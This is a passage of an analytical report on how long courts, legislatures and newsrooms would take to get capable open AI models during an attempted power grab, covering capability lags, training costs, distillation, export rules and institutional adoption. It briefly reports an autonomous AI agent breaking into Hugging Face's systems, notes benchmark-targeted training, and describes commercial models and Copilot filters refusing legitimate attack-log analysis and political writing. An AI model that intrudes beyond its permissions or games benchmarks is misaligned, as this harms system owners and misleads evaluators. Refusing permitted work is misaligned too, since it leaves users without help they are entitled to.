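| CAISI, May 2026 | Tests in five fields, some of them private | Closed model of similar ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
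| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and long simulated attacks | Closed models with similar results | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | Date when closed models stood at GLM-5.3's level | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | First closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why one model can have several lags

The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different models in different months. But estimates for the same model also vary widely. The next table adds figures from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, and from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

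| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | About 2 months (coding only) |
| Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | More than 7 months | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | No dated comparison | About 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | About 8 months | About 6 months |

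*Public tests* make open models look better than they are. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the questions in these tests, which raises the model's score more than its usefulness. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks the leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on such tests than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind. But he also calls their models "genuinely strong" and rejects the idea that they look good only because of the tests.

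Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a public software engineering test, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 at 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. Across 17 benchmarks of various kinds, open models in 2026 trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

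Training for the test may not explain all of this difference. Some public tests have become so easy that good models score almost as well as better ones. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 100%. Private tests can also be unfair to open models if the testers use a hosting company that has set the models up badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's weights itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

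*The choice of skills* also affects the measured lag, but not in a consistent direction. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in general ability, while Epoch found a longer lag in cyber than on its general index. Even two general measures can disagree about the same pair of models. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, which is the time that had passed since OpenAI released o1-preview. But R1 scored below o1-preview on the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, which were prominent at the time. Only an updated version of R1 closed the gap, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

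All the lags in the first table also start at a closed model's public release, so they exclude the holding time (H) before it.

### Long tasks

AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, while its long ones are simulated attacks on a computer network that the model must plan and carry out without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty sticking to a long plan. It regards the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

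UK AISI and CAISI gave the same exercise to Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

A small difference in reliability at each step can produce a gap like that. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 93% of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while one that did so 99% of the time would finish about seven in ten. The two models would score only six points apart on a test of single steps.

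Users can partly make up for unreliability by trying again. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Open models are often cheap enough to run repeatedly. AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Opus models. But repeated attempts help only when someone can recognise the successful one. This is easy when repairing a program and much harder when deciding which of ten accounts of a secret payment is true.

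### Whether the lag is shrinking

Several measures suggest that the lag is shrinking. AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its newer figure is four to seven months. On the Intelligence Index, the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between about two and three and a half months in 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They found that open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, while Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. But there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model and tests the researchers choose to represent each one. Epoch's estimates of the lag on its general index rose slightly over the same period.

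The completed waits also exclude the most recent jumps. AISI recorded some of its largest ever increases in cyber capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will match them. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still far behind. In 41 attempts to turn a known weakness in Chrome's software into an attack, it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best closed models did so about 20 times.

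### Which figure matters in a power grab

In the formula R = H + L + A − S, L should be the lag at release for the capability defenders need. Much of their hardest work would be long and unfamiliar, such as keeping attackers out of a ministry's network for several days or tracing payments through thousands of documents, so the most relevant measurements use private tests or long tasks. AISI's long simulated attacks and CAISI's general assessments give lags of about six to eight months. Three or four months is more realistic for short, common tasks. In the earlier hypothetical case, a release lag of seven months instead of four would delay the defenders' working model from January to April.

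Even these tests are a poor measure of resistance to a power grab. The simulated attacks measure offence on an undefended network, where setting off an alarm has no consequences. Lambert finds very little evidence about how open and closed models compare in law, accounting and other specialist work, the kind of work courts and investigators would need. No test score shows whether a judge will accept evidence that a model finds or whether soldiers will believe a newspaper's report.

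Some evidence supports the earlier point that a trailing model may be good enough. GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind in cyber skills, yet Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A newsroom can transcribe and sort leaked recordings with an older open model, and a better closed model doesn't make the older one any worse at that job. But a trailing model may not be enough for a ministry protecting its network, because attackers with a better model may find a weakness that the ministry's model missed.

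## What lengthens or shortens the release lag

An open developer can catch up with a closed developer by training models more cheaply, learning the closed developer's methods, copying its models' answers or getting more chips. The closed developer also affects the release lag (L), because it decides when the lag starts.

### Falling training costs

It gets cheaper every year to train a model of a given ability, because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the relationship between spending and performance as

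*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts that money into a number of calculations, and *f*ₐ converts those calculations into performance, *p*. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance, so the leaders improve. They call this the *performance effect*. They adapted the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data.

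Because of the performance effect, falling costs don't close the gap by themselves. Suppose performance rises by one level whenever spending or efficiency rises tenfold. The leader spends $1 billion on each model, an open developer spends $100 million, and training becomes ten times more efficient every year. The open developer reaches the leader's current level in a year, but by then the leader is one level higher. If the leader spends *k* times as much and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the lag in years is

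*L* = log *k* / log *g*

Faster efficiency gains shorten the lag, and a bigger budget gap between leading developers and open ones lengthens it. Leading developers' training budgets have grown quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months, while chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together these make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the formula puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget 22 months behind. Open language models trail by much less, which suggests that their developers have had other help. Training costs have probably fallen faster for language models than they did for image classifiers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's updated R1, from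 May 2025, took about an eighth of the computation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released three months earlier that scored about the same. But DeepSeek could also learn from what others had already built, which the formula leaves out.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has little room to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing there. In a direct contest, such as a court case or the defence of a network, even a small lead can be valuable.

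### Published methods and copied answers

Published research saves a smaller developer from repeating the leader's failed experiments. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design, training data and algorithms, but its 2023 paper on GPT-4 included almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues thought leading developers' methods were by then spreading mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who changed jobs. A secret method that halves the leader's training costs has the same effect on the lag as doubling its budget.

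Open developers can also train on a closed model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. They send the closed model many questions, store the answers and train their own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into six smaller models and published them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists distillation among the ways to get a substitute for a restricted model, along with theft, independent development and buying access through intermediaries. It is hard to measure how much distillation shortens the lag, because developers who copy a competitor's model have reason to hide it. Closed developers can block suspicious accounts, but they can't stop distillation completely while they sell their models' answers to the public. Outsiders can't copy the answers of a model that stays inside the company,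 so distillation normally can't start until the model goes on sale.

### Chips and cautious release

US export rules already limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies could import, but those companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule restricting this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

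A chip shortage could lengthen the time between a developer's major releases. Open models would then be further behind on average, even if each one were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot were the only leading open developer and each of its releases trailed the frontier by four months. The best open model would be seven months behind on average with six months between releases, and ten months behind with a year between them.

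Other open developers would fill some of that gap, and the rule doesn't restrict American ones such as Amazon. The US government may also grant licences. But a developer with fewer chips would probably finish each model later, so the lag at release could also grow. The rule doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

Open developers may also slow down by choice. Z.ai, which makes the open GLM models, helped write safety guidelines with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. In these guidelines, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that warning signs of dangerous capabilities should trigger action earlier for open models, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would allow open release only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.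 Either approach would add testing time and could stop some releases altogether, most likely those of models with strong cyber or biological skills.

### Holding time and the 2026 pauses

Outsiders can rarely tell when the holding time (H) before a closed model's public release began. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to The Next Web, it was a version of the company's Mythos model with added safeguards. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, so some people had a model of this kind at least 40 days before the public did, and Anthropic's staff presumably had it even earlier. Fable 5 also blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so the public's wait for those uses continued after the release.

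Even the existence of a capability can stay hidden. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, saying only that the discoveries came "in recent months". Secrecy is reasonable here, since publication would help attackers, but nobody else can work out how long the companies have had this ability, and public test scores would not have revealed the discoveries.

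Anthropic has also deliberately lengthened the holding time. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Such a pause can make open models look closer to the frontier while outsiders wait longer, as the hypothetical case below shows.

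| | No pause | Three-month pause, open developers unaffected | Three-month pause, open developers slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company starts using the model | 1 January | 1 January | 1 January |
| Public closed release | 1 March | 1 June | 1 June |
| Open model reaches the same level | 1 July | 1 July | 1 September |
| Holding time (H) | 2 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Measured release lag (L) | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
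| Total wait (H + L) | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |

If the open developers don't depend on the closed model, the pause cuts the measured lag from four months to one, but the open model still arrives on the same day. If they need the closed model's answers for distillation, they finish later. In the last column, they finish two months later, so the total wait grows from six months to eight even though the measured lag falls from four months to three. If the company withheld its model until October, public rankings would show no lag at this level.

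Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is longer than most public measurements of the lag, as one would expect, since he can see his own company's unreleased models. But he can't see Chinese developers' unreleased models.

Anthropic's other delays slow its own development, so they could narrow the real gap. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones.

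These delays would probably give open developers little extra time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues during it, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60–90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would put it off by about two months. None of these waits would stop a group inside the company from using a finished model for something other than research.

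### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Developers usually withhold a model to delay people who would misuse it. Commey built a mathematical model to examine whether this delays attackers more than defenders. In it, each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*).

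Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, the chance of still having nothing comparable is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. So if the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at the start adds more to the defenders' expected capability at that date. Nobody has measured the real rates, and if they were the reverse of these, release would add more to the attackers' expected capability.

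Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a capable model, gain the most from release. This is the main reason for restriction in Commey's analysis. It compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open release with safeguards | 44% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open release | 31% |
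| Restricted access only | 18% |
| Open release with minimal restrictions | 7% |

These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, restricted access did best in 32% of cases, nearly as often as open release with safeguards.

The calculation changes if the people attempting a power grab already have the model, as they would inside an AI company. Commey considers a similar case, a hostile state that already has a substitute. Withholding takes nothing from that state, so open release is better if

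*b* + *d* − *m* > *ρI*

where *b* is the yearly benefit of wider use, *d* is the yearly harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, and *m* is the yearly cost of extra misuse. *I* is the one-off cost of being unable to withdraw the weights, and *ρ* is the discount rate. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a one-off cost of 100 would require net benefits of more than 35 a year. So restriction could still be right if release made a catastrophic attack much more likely, but it would do nothing to restrain the insiders.

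A similar case occurred on a small scale in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause was IM1, a research model that it used only internally. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. An open model was therefore useful against a more closely held one, but only after the break-in. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that releasing weights would have prevented the attack.

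### A constant lag when progress speeds up

At three times today's pace, the leader would make as much progress during a four-month lag as it now makes in a year. During a seven-month lag, which is typical of the harder tests, it would make 21 months of progress at today's pace. To keep the gap at four months of today's progress, open developers would have to cut their lag to about 40 days.

On Epoch AI's general index, a gap three times the early 2026 average would be 24 points, about the difference between the original GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

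Faster progress could shorten the lag if everyone shared in it. In the earlier example with budgets of $1 billion and $100 million, suppose training became ten times more efficient every four months instead of every year. The open developer's lag would fall from a year to four months, and the leader would still be only one level ahead. But this requires the open developer to get each new method as soon as the leader does. If AI systems inside a closed company discover the methods, the company can keep them private. Some delays also don't shrink as research speeds up. At three times today's pace, a month spent waiting for a chip licence or a safety test would set an open developer back by what is now three months of progress.

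## How long institutions take to put a model to use

The adoption lag (A) begins when an open model's weights come out. The download is the shortest part, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's three terabytes would take about seven hours over a one-gigabit connection. A court or newsroom then has to find machines to run the model, check that it is secure, connect it to files, train people and decide what they may use it for. For most institutions, these steps take longer than the wait for the open model.

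### From a download to a working tool

An institution can run an open model on its own machines, on rented ones, or through a hosting company that charges for each use. Using a host is quickest. Several companies often offer the same open model, so a customer who loses one host can move to another. But using a host means the institution's documents leave its control, which may be unacceptable for sealed court files or the names of a reporter's sources.

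Public bodies must also get new tools through procurement rules and a security review. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that approvals there often take more than a year and that some applicants never get a formal answer. A minor update to approved software goes through the same process as a new tool that reads constituents' private data. Wilson works for a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, and was asking for $500,000 to speed up these reviews.

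Connecting a model to an institution's records can expose old mistakes in who has access to them. Late in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the UK Parliament found that the tool might reach confidential material through old document-sharing links. Parliament paused the full rollout while staff checked who had permission to see what (Davies, 2026, *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*). An open model connected to the same files would have had the same problem.

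People then need training, rules on what they may enter into the model, and time to check its answers. In the summer of 2026 an aide to a US congresswoman pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. That mistake was harmless, but an invented precedent in a ruling against a president would do harm. For its *45th Bi-annual Report*, COSAC, a conference of the EU affairs committees of European Union parliaments, asked those parliaments about the main obstacles to using AI. Of the 33 chambers that replied, 26 named accuracy or reliability. Data protection and legal or ethical concerns came next, with 22 chambers, and 16 mentioned money.

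An institution can skip some of these steps in an emergency. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the July 2026 break-in without a public tender or a year of review. But they were AI engineers who already had suitable machines, and few courts have such staff and equipment.

### What it costs to run a leading open model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Compressing them to half a byte each usually reduces accuracy a little, and the model then needs 1.5 terabytes of fast memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the model and the documents people are working on. At one byte per parameter, an institution would need two such servers.

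The estimate below assumes that a chip rents for $5 an hour and an engineer costs $200,000 a year. Actual prices vary a good deal with contract length and supplier.

| | Small installation | Installation with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, rented all year | 1 ($350,000) | 2 ($700,000) |
| Engineers and security staff | 2 ($400,000) | 5 ($1,000,000) |
| Total per year | $750,000 | $1.7 million |

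The small installation could probably serve a few dozen people at once, but it would stop whenever the server failed. In both cases, staff cost more than chips. An institution can download a model, but it still needs people to install updates, watch for intruders, connect the model to its records and test the answers.

This is cheap for a finance ministry but not for a local newspaper or a provincial court. Wilson also proposed a $650,000 fund to let eight agencies that support the US Congress test AI tools, which is less than one small installation would cost for a year. An institution that uses a model only occasionally can pay a host to run it instead. AISI estimated that one long run of GLM-5.2 costs $46, and at that rate 1,000 long tasks would cost $46,000. Smaller open models need much less hardware and may be good enough for transcription or translation.

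### Personal use and institutional use

Most surveys measure whether people use AI, which is weak evidence of how long institutions take to put a model to use. A judge can start asking ChatGPT legal questions within a minute, but the court still hasn't adopted the model. The judge's account can't search the court's files, colleagues can't take over the work if the judge is arrested, and the provider can close the account.

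Institutional use means that a tool works on the institution's own records, several people can run it, and there is a procedure for relying on its results. A measures this kind of use. Personal use can still help in a crisis. A reporter can have a model transcribe a leaked recording without anyone's permission, and a legislator's aide can ask one to compare a decree with the constitution. But one person with a chatbot can't protect a ministry's network or produce evidence that a court will accept.

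### Courts

In 2023 UNESCO surveyed people who work in justice systems. It received more than 500 replies from 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. UNESCO (2024) reported that 44% of respondents already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

Better evidence exists for the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. They preferred tools inside the legal databases they already used, such as Westlaw. The low response rate makes these figures uncertain, since judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

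State courts show the difference between personal and institutional use most clearly. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey with the National Center for State Courts, covered 116 judges and other court professionals. An overwhelming majority used AI in some way, mostly through public chatbots. Just over 10% said their court had integrated AI into its operations, 17% said it planned to within a year, and more than 70% said it had no such plans. In the previous year's edition, 17% of 443 respondents said their court was using generative AI, according to LawSites (2025). The newer question is stricter and the sample is much smaller, so the lower figure does not show that courts stopped using AI.

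### Legislatures

About 88% of parliaments now report using AI, according to preliminary data in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments. The IPU's summary of a May 2026 meeting of officials from 23 parliaments describes much of this use as informal and undeclared. The IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports that no participant in a poll at a November 2025 conference claimed that their parliament had reached an advanced stage.

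Of the 36 parliamentary chambers that had replied to COSAC by February 2026, 27 had AI tools and ten had a dedicated AI team. The chambers used the tools most often for drafting or summarising, research, and translation. Only five used them to analyse proposed laws, which would be among the most useful tasks when a leader is trying to expand their power through legislation.

The US House of Representatives reviewed and tested AI tools for more than two years before it adopted Copilot, according to FedScoop. It banned staff from using Copilot in 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would introduce the tool, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). Offices could sign up from January 2026. By August, roughly half of the 6,000 licences were in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026),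 a Washington Post investigation. Many staff also used ChatGPT or Claude, and most of those interviewed did not know the rules.

The House's version of Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party or politician. In the UK, Copilot blocked a member of parliament from writing a newsletter, and Parliament's technical staff are investigating the filter with Microsoft. A legislature resisting a self-coup would have to write the kind of text these filters block. The legislature could remove the filter from an open model, but it can only ask Microsoft to change Copilot.

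The UK Parliament aims to have 1,000 active users of the full version of Copilot by April 2027. On a smaller scale, several months of work for the office that handles written questions produced a search tool that finds duplicate questions. The accompanying editing tool made less progress, and the office decided to apply fewer editing rules instead of using it.

### Newsrooms and civil services

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists between August and November 2024. It found that 56% used AI at work at least once a week, most commonly for transcription, translation and checking grammar. Only 12% used it at least monthly to check facts or sources. Sixty percent said their newsroom had integrated AI to some degree, but nearly all of them described the integration as limited.

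Personal use has probably grown since then. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets. A fifth said they didn't use AI, down from a third a year earlier. Newsrooms have changed less. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) describes a survey of 448 people, mostly senior managers, in 86 countries, in which 57% had no AI expert in the newsroom and 61% offered no formal training in new skills. AI agents, which carry out several steps without supervision, were most common in transcription and translation, but only 10% used them even there. A consultancy that sells AI advice to publishers co-produced this survey, but the figures are consistent with the Reuters Institute's.

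The UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial in the Department for Business and Trade, with 1,000 licences, also found that people saved time on some tasks, but found no solid evidence that the department became more productive.

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and had deployed or piloted about half of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That is 105% more than in 2024 if that year's total was 1,757, as Global Government Forum reports, but about 70% more if it was 2,133, as PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* reports. Reported uses of generative AI grew faster, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 across eleven agencies, according to the GAO's *Generative AI Use and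 Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). A small chatbot and a nationwide system each count as one use, so these totals show that agencies are trying AI more often, but not how much they depend on it.

### Why courts, legislatures and newsrooms are slow

Some of the delay protects what these institutions exist to protect. A judge must decide on evidence that both sides can see and challenge, and must give reasons. If a judge relied on a model's summary that the parties never saw, the loser might have grounds for appeal. Running an open model inside the courthouse would help keep files confidential, but it wouldn't make the model's reasoning any easier to challenge.

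Authority is also dispersed. Among the federal judges Jaitley and colleagues surveyed, about a third permitted AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. No chief judge can order them all to start using it. Congress leaves most decisions to hundreds of separate offices, and a newspaper's editors may have to persuade reporters who think AI threatens their profession.

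Other delays are less useful. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, has tested AI for summarizing bills for years and still has a backlog of thousands of summaries. The acting head of the Library of Congress, which houses the service, told the House that the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson objects that no AI system can meet that standard, so money spent on a large platform would be wasted. The objection is sound for first drafts, which a person can correct, but weaker for a final text that lawmakers will rely on without checking.

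Institutions have moved faster when they extended software they already used, as the House did with Microsoft, or started with a narrow set of documents. One of the UK Parliament's pilots, an assistant that searches Parliament's research site, gave promising results with little setup. Officials at the IPU meeting found that banning unapproved tools rarely worked and that staff needed a good approved alternative. One institution built a library of tested connections so that the AI tools its staff had chosen could use approved systems.

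### The executive's advantage over its overseers

Delays in adopting AI give one branch of government an advantage only if another branch is slower. Executives often adopt AI early, while legislatures fall behind in examining how executives use it. PSA Parliaments calls this the "intra-government pacing problem" and warns that it reinforces the executive's existing dominance.

The US Department of Defense shows how quickly an executive agency can move when its leader insists. It opened an AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told every member of the department to log in and start using it immediately. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department went from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million in June. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026)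 reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by the end of August, in a workforce of about 3 million.

The department's work has changed less than these numbers suggest. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the June figure as daily users. But the department's announcement of its first million, reported by MeriTalk, counted "unique users", who may have logged in only once. Most of the work is routine and unclassified, such as contracts and personnel records, and doing it faster would not make an army much better at staging a coup.

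The Department of War's plans for newer models matter more. A January 2026 memo told it to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That would be much faster than the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on the government's Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

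The department has been slower in practice to add new suppliers. It announced in January 2026 that it would add the chatbot Grok, and about a month later that it would add ChatGPT, but neither reached GenAI.mil until 31 August. Removing a supplier also takes time. President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the deadline for finishing was the end of September.

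Even so, the overseers are further behind. Suppose a defence ministry meets a 30-day target and a legislature needs a year to approve a new tool. If both start on the day a closed model goes on sale, the ministry can use it 11 months before the legislature can. If the legislature waits four months for an open model before starting its approval process, the gap grows to 15 months. Releasing the open model on the same day as the closed one would remove only those four months.

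The difference is probably smaller for the secret networks of intelligence agencies, where security rules slow everyone down, and larger for a president's personal staff. Some overseers are quicker than others. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, has its own innovation lab, while most other agencies that support Congress have nothing similar.

### Slow diffusion and fast uptake

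*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use those products, and reorganising work around them. The last stage brings most of the benefit and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect it to take decades, because it depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change.

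Narayanan and Kapoor give the electric factory as an example. Owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor around many small motors and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also think surveys exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

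Later evidence partly supports them. In May 2026, only 19.5% of US companies were using AI, slightly fewer than before, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Fortune (2026). Among establishments with more than 250 employees, the share was 36%. Courts have also done little to integrate AI, although personal use is widespread.

GenAI.mil is the best evidence that institutions can adopt AI quickly. Within six months, one of the world's largest bureaucracies gave about half its staff a tool that few of them had used at work before. The House went from banning Copilot to buying 6,000 licences in little more than a year. An institution can deliver a chatbot through computers it already has, whereas electric factories needed new buildings. AI can also do some of the adoption work, such as writing the software that connects a model to a database.

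Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how long courts and legislatures will take to reorganise themselves around AI. But A is only the time they take to put a model to use, which doesn't require reorganisation. A court that can search ten years of procurement records in an afternoon has a useful tool even if its judges otherwise work as they did in 1990. A is therefore much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though much longer than the few minutes it takes to open an account.

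### A range for the adoption lag

The estimates below are for a court, legislature or large newsroom that wants a model working securely on its own records. The typical values are judgements based on the cases above, because nobody has measured A directly.

| | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adoption | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Replacing the model in a running system | 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |

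For *first adoption*, a well-funded institution with firm leadership can expect to take about six months at best. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil about five months after a presidential directive on AI. The slow case is based on the House's review, which took more than two years. A newsroom with its own engineers could have a transcription tool within weeks, while a court without a budget for AI might take longer than 24 months or never start.

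*Replacing a model* is faster because the machines, permissions, connections and trained staff are already there. The main work is checking that the new model doesn't make new kinds of mistakes. The fast case is based on the Pentagon's 30-day target, and the slow case on the seven months or more it took to add Grok. DoorDash's estimates, from almost immediately to six months, fall mostly within this range. According to the IPU, one parliament had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice in spring 2026 because its provider had switched off the model it was using. An institution running an open model on its own machines could have kept using it while testing a replacement.

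The earlier hypothetical case assumed a six-month adoption lag, which is optimistic for an institution starting from nothing. With the typical values, the usable catch-up time would be 15 months for first adoption and six months for a replacement.

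## Whether catch-up arrives before consolidation ends

Defenders catch up in time if the usable catch-up time (R) is shorter than the consolidation time (T). An open model that reaches a court after 15 months could be a great help in a takeover that lasts four years, but not in a coup that is over in a day.

### The formula on a timeline

The formula R = H + L + A − S counts months along one timeline. Let month 0 be the first open move, and suppose the group is inside an AI company and can use a new model as soon as the company does. If the group has a head start of S months, internal use begins at month −S. The public release comes H months later, and the open model follows L months after that. Defenders have the open model in working use after another A months, at month −S + H + L + A, which is R.

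The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical case, which has a holding time of two months, a release lag of four months and a head start of three months.

| Event | Month | Date |
|---|---|---|
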